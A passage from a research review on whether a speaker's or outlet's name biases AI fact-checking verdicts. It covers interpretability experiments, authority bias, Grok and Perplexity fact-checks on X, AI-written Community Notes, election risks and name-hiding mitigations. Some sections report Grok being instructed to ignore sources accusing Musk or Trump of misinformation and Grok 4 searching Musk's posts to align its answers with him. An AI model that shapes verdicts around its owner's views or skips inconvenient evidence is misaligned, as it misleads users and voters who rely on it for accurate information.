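A transfer of 0 means that the replacement left the *Enquirer* page's score unchanged, and a transfer of 1 means that the page got the *Daily Mail*'s score. In the first 18 of the model's 28 layers, the transfer was at most 0.05. It rose to 0.37 at layer 19 and 0.85 at layer 21. The average score was −4.59 for the *Enquirer* and +1.48 for the *Daily Mail*, so a transfer of 0.85 would raise the *Enquirer*'s score to about +0.6 and change the model's answer from "No" to "Yes".

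Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgement in layers 19 to 21. They replaced activations only at the last position in the prompt, so earlier layers may have processed the name at other positions. InternVL3-8B, a model from a second family, showed the same jump about two-thirds of the way through its layers.

Liao and Cao then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations at layer 20 into thousands of simpler patterns. One pattern was active for outlets the model rated untrustworthy. Adding this pattern to the activations for reputable outlets narrowed the gap between the two groups by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. The scores of poorly sourced articles under reputable names fell from +1.58 to −0.76, so the model no longer rated them credible. Adding the pattern also lowered the scores of reputable outlets that they hadn't used to find it, but by less.

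Changing an article's byline from "By a contributor" to "By Bob Woodward", the Watergate reporter, had less than a tenth of the effect of better sourcing. This is weak evidence that people's names matter less than outlets' names, because the question was about the news source, so there was little reason for the author to affect the answer.

### Sources and users

Even an unnamed source can change a model's answer. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45–88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

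The researchers calculated separate directions for sources and users, and removed each from the activations. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a source that was wrong by 69.6 percentage points, and with a user who was wrong by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the user by 41.6 points and with the source by 10.8. Training a model not to defer to its users may therefore do little to stop it deferring to sources.

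A politician whose claim is being checked is neither the user nor a verified source. A model might treat the politician like one of these or like neither, so we can't use these results to predict how a politician's name would affect a verdict.

### Training models to recognise truth

Training for accuracy can also produce a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score text so that post-training can steer an assistant towards high-scoring replies. They trained models of each of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements, and had every model score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

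In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models. The lean also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher when the topic was labour unions and right-leaning ones when it was taxes.

The researchers had removed the few explicitly political examples from the training data, so they couldn't explain the result. Judging by a simple model that considered only short sequences of words, writing style might explain the lean for one of the four collections, but not for the others. Some of the left-leaning statements might also have relied on more accurate facts, but the experiment didn't measure this.

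Later work supports a leftward tendency, but *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies which found that earlier tests had exaggerated its size and that small changes in a question's format could shift the result substantially. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models leaned left on some topics and right on others.

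Like a reaction to loaded wording, this kind of lean comes from the statement itself rather than the speaker's identity, so a name-swap test wouldn't detect it.

### What this means for politicians' names

None of these experiments examined a model's internals while it fact-checked claims attributed to politicians. Kim and colleagues showed that a politician's name can cause a model's activations to represent that politician's ideology. AlDahoul and Zaki showed that information about a speaker can influence a true/false answer through a single direction in the activations. It is still unknown whether ideology influences verdicts in the same way.

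To test whether a model's internal representation of a speaker's party affects its verdicts, researchers could give it the same claims under the names of Democrats and Republicans and average the difference in activations. They could then steer the model along the resulting direction and see whether "False" became more likely. They would need several politicians from each party, as in a name-swap test.

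Existing results don't show how large the effect would be. A poster's job moved OLMo-2's answers by about half a percentage point, while a masthead moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B from almost certain distrust to almost certain trust. A fact-check is more like the job experiment, because the question is about the claim. But a famous politician's name gives a model much more information than a job title like "line cook", and the model may have been trained on hundreds of fact-checks of that politician.

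No one can reliably predict which politicians would benefit from what the training text says about them. OLMo-2's base model slightly favoured lower-status posters, and post-training reversed this preference without removing the model's information about their jobs. A politician's name could similarly help their claims in one version of a model and hurt them in the next.

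## Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity on X

The bots X users ask to check posts include Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and one from Perplexity, an AI search company. Users don't give the bots the same post under two different names, so the results don't show whether changing the name would change the verdict.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 for *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Wack and Warren report in *Fact-check? True!* (2026) that a September 2026 revision of the paper gives the total as 1,555,275.

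In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that the median reply had only 44 views.

In most of these exchanges, the author's name should not affect the verdict. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the requests Grok answered, 89.8% were about whether a claim was true, and 4.6% were about whether someone had really said the words.

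### How often the bots agree with each other and with people

Renault and colleagues compared the two bots on posts both rated, and asked human fact-checkers to rate a sample of 100 posts. In the revised version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and human fact-checkers, 100 posts | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers, 100 posts | 57.7% |
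| Human fact-checkers with each other, 100 posts | 64.0% |
| Grok-3 and human fact-checkers, 188 posts | 57.9% |
| Human fact-checkers with each other, 188 posts | 59.3% |

In the smaller sample, both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. In the larger sample, Grok-3's agreement rate was only 1.4 percentage points lower than the fact-checkers' rate. The fact-checkers disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten, so a bot that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

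Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and the other "false", on 13.6% of the posts both rated, and disagreed more mildly on another 33.8%. If both bots were judging the same claim, at least one was wrong whenever their verdicts were opposite, so their error rates on the posts both rated averaged at least 6.8%. Some of those errors could be due to authors' names, but the bots could also have found different evidence or been inconsistent. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found Grok's fact-checking inconsistent during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

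Agreement looks much higher in Wack and Warren's data, where a Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But these figures leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims Perplexity couldn't resolve, so they don't show that the two systems have converged since 2025.

### Why Republican-leaning accounts got worse verdicts

Grok and Perplexity were both more likely to rate a post inaccurate when it came from a Republican-leaning account, though not necessarily a politician's. As with PolitiFact's counts, the gap alone doesn't show bias, because the two sides posted different things.

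The simplest explanation is that Republican-leaning accounts posted more false claims. Renault and colleagues point out that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people found the same pattern. That makes the gap less likely to be peculiar to AI. However, authors' names may have influenced those raters too.

The gap could also come from which posts users choose to ask about. Suppose each side publishes 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are false. Users ask the bot to check 3% of each side's true posts, 20% of the false Republican posts and 10% of the false Democratic ones. A bot that made no mistakes would then rate as false 43% of the Republican posts it checked (200 of 470) and 27% of the Democratic ones (100 of 370), even though both sides published the same share of false posts.

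Users ask about many true posts. When Grok gave a clear verdict in Wack and Warren's sample, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. The share of true posts could therefore differ a lot between the parties.

The data count against the version of this explanation in which Democrats create the gap by submitting the worst Republican posts. Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, yet the gap appeared with both bots. Users from both parties were also more likely to request checks of Republicans' posts. But users from both parties might still notice the same outrageous posts, perhaps because those posts spread furthest.

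A third possibility is that the bots doubt a claim more when a Republican-leaning account makes it. Finding the gap in two bots doesn't rule this out, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In the experiments on sentiment towards politicians, many models leaned the same way. The wording of claims could also matter, as it did in the German experiment, if one side uses more judgmental language.

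The posts that both bots rated offer a partial test of bias. Suppose Grok's party gap on those posts were 10 percentage points and Perplexity's were 20. Neither the accuracy of the posts nor users' choices could explain the difference, because the posts are the same, so at least one bot would have to be treating the two sides' posts differently for some other reason. The comparison couldn't show which bot, or whether the cause was the name on the post or its wording. It would also miss any bias the bots shared.

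Researchers could also look at posts that carry a Community Note. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that in an early version of the study, the bots rated as true 21–28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading. If the bots did this much more often for Democratic posts than for Republican ones, that would point to unequal treatment. But the two parties' noted posts might differ in how hard they are to check, so this comparison wouldn't be conclusive either.

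The sample of 188 posts that human fact-checkers rated is too small to detect partisan bias in the bot unless the bias is very large. If the posts were split evenly between the parties and the bot reversed the human verdict on 40% of them, the difference in how harshly it treated the two parties, relative to the humans, would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 percentage points.

### A test that would separate the explanations

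To isolate the effect of the name, researchers could take posts that users had asked about and show each one to the model with its real author's name, with the name of a comparable author from the other side, and with no name. They would need to exclude first-person posts and any that would make sense only from an author on one side. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the model sees | Republican posts rated inaccurate | Democratic posts rated inaccurate | Gap in points |
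|---|---|---|---|
| Real author | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| No author | 48% | 36% | 12 |
| Author from the other party | 46% | 37% | 9 |

Putting a Republican name instead of a Democratic one on the same posts raises the "inaccurate" share by 4 points for Republican posts and 2 points for Democratic posts, an average of 3. Removing the names also shrinks the gap between Republican and Democratic posts by 3 points, from 15 to 12. Names would therefore explain about a fifth of the original gap, and the posts themselves would explain the rest.

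With a flip rate of 10%, researchers would need about 870 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a net effect of 3 points. They would also need to repeat the prompts to measure the noise floor. To find out whether the remaining 12 points came from the parties' honesty or from users' choices, they would need a random sample of everything the two sides had posted, checked by people who couldn't see who wrote each post.

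The test would be easiest to run through the interface that companies offer to developers (the API), but the model may behave differently there. Renault and colleagues found that API versions of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The bot may use different instructions, search results or models, so an API test that found no bias wouldn't show that the bot was fair.

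To test the bot itself, researchers would have to publish the same claim from two accounts and ask the bot about both. To avoid spreading falsehoods, they could use only true claims that people tend to doubt, and count how often the bot called them false for each account. This wouldn't detect a bot that was too lenient towards one side's false claims. The accounts would also need similar ages, followers and posting histories, or the bot might react to those differences instead.

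### Readers and the bot's own name

The name of the fact-checker can also affect how readers respond. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by AI models. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

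This experiment measured what readers believed and didn't test whether the speaker's name changed the verdict. It does show why reassuring people that Grok is fair would be hard. Even if a test found that swapping the speaker's name had no effect on Grok's verdicts, one party's supporters might still discount them.

In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers couldn't tell what evidence the verdict was based on.

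### Instructions and searches that singled people out

A company can make a bot treat particular people differently even if the underlying model is unbiased. In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company adds to its chatbot's conversations, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

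xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025). He said that an employee had made it without asking for confirmation, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

The instruction limited the evidence the bot could use. An article that debunks a false claim by Trump may well mention that he spread misinformation, so a bot following the instruction would have to ignore some of the best evidence against the claim. If another politician had made the same claim, the bot could have used everything it found. Nolan's report doesn't measure how many verdicts the instruction changed. A name-swap test could have detected the difference, but only if it had used the bot with its full instructions during the short time this one was included.

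In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering opinion questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject (Willison, 2025, *Grok*).

Willison also reproduces xAI's explanation that, when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was made by xAI. It then searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

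In the documented cases, Musk's name affected which evidence Grok gathered, even though nobody had asked about him. Those cases involve opinions and don't show that Grok did the same when it checked facts. If it had, a claim Musk had posted would have had an unfair advantage, because his own posts would have counted in its favour.

The same month, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025). The instruction names no politician, but it could help those whose claims the press most often contradicts. It apparently didn't turn Grok away from mainstream sources for good, since Mantzarlis found in March 2026 that Grok still relied on sources Musk had disparaged, including Wikipedia and Reuters (*Who gets Grokked the most?*, 2026).

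Outsiders still cannot easily find out what instructions Grok receives. In October 2026, the company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University published a study of how models advise people to vote. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 American races, while OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97% when forced to choose, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also found extra, hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests.

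Grok's choices when giving vote advice seemed to depend heavily on its searches. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. If its fact-checking verdicts also favour one side, retrieval may be the first thing to check. But vote advice is a poor guide to verdicts. In 2025 Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, the opposite of what a simple preference for Republicans would produce. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and different versions of Grok.

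### AI-written Community Notes

Grok and Perplexity's answers appear on X without human approval, whereas people must approve an AI-written Community Note before X displays it. Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect AI writers that propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that both people and AI may write notes but only people decide which ones appear.

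The approval system places raters on a spectrum of opinion based on how they rated earlier notes, to determine whether a note's supporters have differing views (Mohammadi et al., 2026).

AI writers produced 5–10% of the notes visible each day in autumn 2025, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), and about 18% of helpful notes in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. By June, a single AI writer was producing more than half. In February 2026 X also began testing Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note at a user's request and contributors then improve it. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* identifies that AI as Grok, so if Grok's output varies with who wrote a post, that could now affect the draft contributors start from.

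Raters approve of much of this work. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Raters accepted 88.8% of the AI notes that completed the review process and 68.5% of the human ones, and AI notes also had a higher acceptance rate on political posts. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) made a fairer comparison by using notes on the same posts, 1,614 written by their AI system and 1,332 by people. A conference version, *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, reports that raters with different political leanings rated the AI's notes higher.

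These results are good evidence that the notes are useful, but not that AI writers treat authors equally. Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same post, so the ratings can't show what the AI would have written if someone else had posted the same words.

Raters can stop a note that is obviously wrong about a person. One AI writer wrote that a September 2025 incident happened after Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and another called him a private citizen while he was president. CJR reports that raters rejected both notes. The mistakes probably came from outdated associations with Trump's name.

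Raters should also block many notes that are unfair to one party, since that party's usual sympathisers will probably rate them badly. The same rule can block accurate notes that one side dislikes, and an unfair note about a public figure whom both sides distrust could still pass.

Raters see one note on one post, so they can't tell whether the AI would have ignored the same claim from someone else. Suppose an AI reviews 100 equally misleading posts from each party and writes accurate notes on 60 of the Republican posts and 40 of the Democratic ones. If raters approve a fifth of each group, X displays 12 corrections of Republicans and 8 of Democrats. All 20 notes are accurate, but the AI was biased in which posts it left without a note. To detect this bias, researchers would have to give the AI the same post under different account names and compare how often it proposed a note.

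X's rules also hide leniency by AI fact-checkers, because only notes that call a post misleading can appear under it. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts, and X displayed none of them. So if an AI trusts one politician too much, readers see no mistake to reject. A public note also can't defend an author whom Grok has wrongly doubted.

CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes written between September and early November 2025, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. Even an unapproved note can spread a false claim. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post he later deleted.

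Approving a note also takes much longer than getting an answer from Grok. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok usually replied within about a minute. X displayed notes on 3.3% of the posts that users had asked about, and those notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Readers of nearly all these posts therefore had no correction approved by raters with opposing views to compare with Grok's verdict.

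## Risks to elections

Unequal verdicts could harm an election only if voters asked AI systems about candidates' claims and the verdicts depended on who made each claim. The errors would also have to favour one side, and readers would have to believe the verdicts. The result would change only if those beliefs changed some votes.

There is good evidence that Americans use chatbots for election information and that wrong verdicts change what readers believe. The evidence is weakest on whether these errors favour one side.

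### How many voters ask chatbots

In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 8% of American voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information, as Wilkins reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026). The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) puts the share of adults between 8% and 40%, depending on how pollsters ask. The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

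About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them, according to McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Many more people see AI answers without asking for them, since 65% of Americans say they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

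None of these figures measures how many people asked whether a politician's claim was true. Asking a chatbot for the date of an election counts as using it for election information, but the question involves no candidate's name that could bias the answer. Renault and colleagues did collect 1.67 million fact-checking requests, but these came from English-speaking users worldwide, in a year without a midterm.

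### Do the errors favour one side?

Researchers have hardly tested whether the chatbots voters use give rival candidates different verdicts on the same claim. Chalehchaleh and colleagues found small effects with job titles, and AlDahoul and Zaki found shifts in both directions with party labels.

The direction of a chatbot's partisan bias matters as much as its size. If one popular chatbot doubted Republicans slightly more and another doubted Democrats slightly more, their effects would partly cancel out across the whole electorate, but not for a voter who used only one of them. Grok and GPT recommended opposite parties when researchers asked for voting advice in 2026, so different systems can lean different ways on at least one political task.

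Changing a voter's beliefs also may not change their vote. In 2016, corrections from Swire and colleagues changed Trump supporters' beliefs but not their voting plans. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites research suggesting that talking to chatbots can sway voters' opinions, but a conversation about the candidates can cover far more than a verdict on one claim.

### Readers believe wrong verdicts

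An early experiment with ChatGPT 3.5 showed that a wrong verdict can make people doubt a true claim. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, some saw fact-checks by people, and some saw none.

ChatGPT wrongly labeled four of 20 true headlines as false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to view its fact-checks than among people who saw none. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

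That model recognised only three of the 20 true headlines as true, so its error rate can't be used to estimate that of chatbots in 2026. A more recent experiment suggests that readers still follow wrong verdicts from a much better system. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning views, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and views.

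In the first study, 412 people used both bots, and in the second, 293 people chose one. They rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after talking to a bot about it.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
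| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the name attached to a claim could affect trust in it. If a bot called a true claim "true" under one candidate's name and "false" under the other's, trust in the claim would differ by about two points on a scale from 1 to 5. For a false claim, the difference would be a little over one point. The estimate is rough because the headlines the bots misjudged may have been harder to judge or easier to doubt than the others.

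Experiments have produced conflicting results on uncertain verdicts. In the earlier experiment, belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about them. If so, a system could help a candidate just by hedging about that candidate's false claims. But in both later studies, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines. The earlier result is weak evidence that hedging helps a speaker because it rests on only two headlines.

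### The politics of the reader and the bot

In one study, readers didn't need to share a fact-checking bot's politics to believe it. When a true headline went against a reader's own politics, trust in it rose less if the reader saw the bot as politically distant. The bot's perceived politics made no detectable difference for other true headlines or for false ones.

In the second study, people tended to choose the bot that matched their politics. 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If each bot favoured its own side's speakers, most of its errors would reach people who already agreed with that side. These errors might strengthen existing views more often than they changed votes.

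University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes another study, of 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. In it, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and gave more weight to the reputation of the news source.

The title is a little misleading, because the finding is that AI had no advantage over people among conservatives, not that conservatives ignored it. Readers who rely on a source's reputation could also count that reputation twice if the AI system had already factored it in.

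### What an accusation of bias does

Even a fair fact-checker loses influence if people hear that it is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold.

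Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their party. The strongest version also described the political donations and statements of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest one, so the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

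The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more. A general notice that AI systems may be biased, which did not name a side, had no detectable effect.

Democrats and Republicans used the same model, but Democrats read that it leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left. The two accusations worked about equally well. A campaign could therefore weaken accurate fact-checks of its candidate by calling the chatbot biased, whether or not it is. If researchers found that a chatbot treated candidates unequally, the accusation would be easier to make and harder to answer.

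Almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, so telling voters that a chatbot is biased would only partly protect them from its errors. However, the experiment concerned persuasion about economics, and people may react differently to a short verdict on a politician's claim.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested how ChatGPT's election answers varied between users. It recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each sent the same questions from their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

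The researchers measured ordinary variation by comparing answers given under the same memory setting. Memory changed the slant by more than this variation, though only by about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, one of which went to a Democrat in Michigan who had said that protecting democracy mattered most.

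This audit varied the person asking about a claim, whereas a name-swap test varies the person the claim is attributed to. A lean towards the asker's party pushes Democrats and Republicans apart, so it may barely change the overall result, but a bias against one candidate's claims pushes every user in the same direction.

The effects could also combine, so that a chatbot might doubt a Republican senator's claim more when a Democrat asks about it. The Princeton project didn't test this, because its questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, voting advice and local news. The project describes its results as preliminary.

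### Partisan sites that look like local news

Chatbots also gave voters evidence from partisan sites without identifying the sites as partisan. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit that NewsGuard's analysts published in Politico in September. The analysts asked seven chatbots about elections, using prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resembled local newspapers. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one called a cited site partisan.

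ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few answers per chatbot, the ranking of those in between is unreliable. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often, so the chatbots may have cited them more simply because there was more to find. NewsGuard also sells ratings of news sites, so it has a financial interest in the problem.

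NPR found a similar pattern in close House races, where ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin that posed as local news and promoted Democrats, while Google's products avoided promoting the sites (Huo, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, 2026). ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those NPR tested (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). One site, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann.

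Such sites could let a candidate's name affect a fact-check by changing which articles a search returns. A search for a claim by McCann might return several articles from the *Beacon*, while his opponent might have no equivalent site. Neither audit tested the chatbots on checking claims, so it isn't known how often this happens.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a study, commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, of 151,872 chatbot answers about 63 close races. When questions reflected common attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. The share going to local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets and fact-checkers also gained. The study used attacks on Democrats only, so it can't show whether chatbots would look for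 evidence differently if the target were a Republican.

### Plain mistakes in the midterms

The same study found many errors unrelated to who made a claim. In an October sample, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Among answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. Gardner reports that 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

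The *Washington Post* had chatbots produce 3,000 voter guides. According to Wilkins, the chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they gave were wrong. They therefore gave the right district about 41% of the time (0.52 × 0.78). One guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that wasn't up for election.

### How large could a name's effect be?

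Nobody knows the net directional effect of politicians' names on the chatbots voters use, but a hypothetical one-point effect shows the scale. Applied to the 1.67 million fact-check requests on X, it gives

1,670,000 × 0.01 = 16,700 verdicts.

This is how many more claims a bot would rate false if every claim came from the disfavoured party instead of the other one. In practice, many posts have no party and the rest come from both sides. If 40% of the requests were about Democrats or Republicans, split evenly, the disfavoured party would receive

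1,670,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3,340

extra "false" verdicts. Some of these might even be correct, because the bias could consist of leniency towards the other party's false claims.

The number of votes lost would be much smaller than the number of wrong verdicts. In a race with a million voters, suppose 8% ask a chatbot about the same true claim by one candidate. If the candidate's name raises the rate of "false" verdicts by one percentage point, 800 of those 80,000 people get a wrong verdict because of the name. If belief falls by 12.75 points, as it did in the experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, about 100 of them stop believing the claim. If one in ten of those people then changes their vote, which is a guess, the candidate loses about ten votes. If 40% of voters ask, the candidate loses about 50.

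However, an average effect of one point could come from a model that is slightly biased on every claim or from one that always reverses its verdict on one claim in a hundred. If that claim dominated the end of the campaign, all 80,000 people would get the wrong verdict. About 10,000 would stop believing the claim, and the candidate would lose roughly 1,000 votes, which could decide a very close race. Researchers assessing the risk to an election should therefore report which verdicts change, as well as the average effect.

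### Small biases and ordinary errors

Ordinary errors are probably far more common than errors caused by names. The bots that He and colleagues built gave wrong or inconclusive verdicts on roughly 9–20% of headlines. At a 10% error rate, 1.67 million requests would produce 167,000 wrong verdicts, ten times the 16,700 in the simple calculation.

The argument for worrying about small biases is that a consistent bias adds up, while random errors mostly cancel out between the parties. If 40% of the requests concerned partisan speakers, 66,800 of the errors would be about them. If each of those errors were equally likely to hurt either party, the typical imbalance would be about 260 verdicts (the square root of 66,800). The one-point bias produces an imbalance of 3,340 verdicts, about 13 times as large.

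But a chatbot's errors aren't independent like coin tosses, because it tends to repeat a mistake to everyone who asks about the same claim. If the 66,800 errors came from 668 claims that people asked about 100 times each, the typical imbalance would be 100 × √668, or about 2,600. That is nearly as large as the imbalance from the name. So ordinary inaccuracy can also help one side substantially, although the side it helps may change from one election to the next.

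Inaccuracy also does damage regardless of which party gains. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's error loses their vote, whereas one who doubts a true claim may still vote the same way. At the rate Gardner reports, 100,000 questions about how to vote would produce 5,900 answers that could mislead someone in this way. By comparison, a one-percentage-point effect from the speaker's name would add at most 1,000 "false" verdicts per 100,000 claims.

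On the evidence from 2026, inaccuracy is a more serious problem than bias caused by a public figure's name, because auditors have found many errors in the chatbots voters use. The bias could become relatively more important as accuracy improves. If a chatbot's error rate fell from 10% to 2% and a bias of one percentage point remained, the bias would be half as large as the error rate instead of a tenth.

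## Ways to reduce the effect

The simplest way to stop a name from influencing a verdict is to leave it out of the model's input. For a claim like Kitzhaber's about Oregon's trade, this removes almost no useful information, because the claim can be checked without identifying who made it.

### Hiding the name

A claim can still reveal who made it after the name is removed, as the Spanish experiment shows. Yeste and colleagues replaced the leaders' names, parties, campaign hashtags and account handles with placeholders. They kept other politicians' names because many posts, especially those about corruption, would have had little content without them. Their keyword search still flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one leader's name. For example, only Sánchez could plausibly have posted on behalf of the government.

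A post in that 46% may rule out one leader and still fit the other two, so the figure isn't the share of posts that identify their author. But a model may pick up subtler clues, and Yeste and colleagues suggest that their model may have partly recognised Abascal's unsigned posts. They had told it not to guess the author, but they didn't test whether it could. A developer could ask the model who wrote each anonymised claim and check whether its answers beat chance.

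Hiding the name also does not help when the question is whether the person said the words, or when the claim contains "I" or "my". Even when the name is removed from the claim, the evidence found by a search can reveal it.

Developers can also hide which news outlet an article comes from, but they have to hide its web address as well as its name. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels or academic papers. They measured how much more often a model chose items from one site than comparable items from an average site. Showing the sites' names and web addresses raised this difference by 5.8 percentage points for favoured sites and lowered it by 5.9 for disfavoured ones. In nine of the 11 models compared, more than 80% of this change came from the web address alone. Deleting "Fox News" from an article's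 text may therefore achieve little if the address stays. Hiding outlets also removes useful information, and a model that can't tell a statistics office from an anonymous blog may trust the wrong one.

### Judging in two passes

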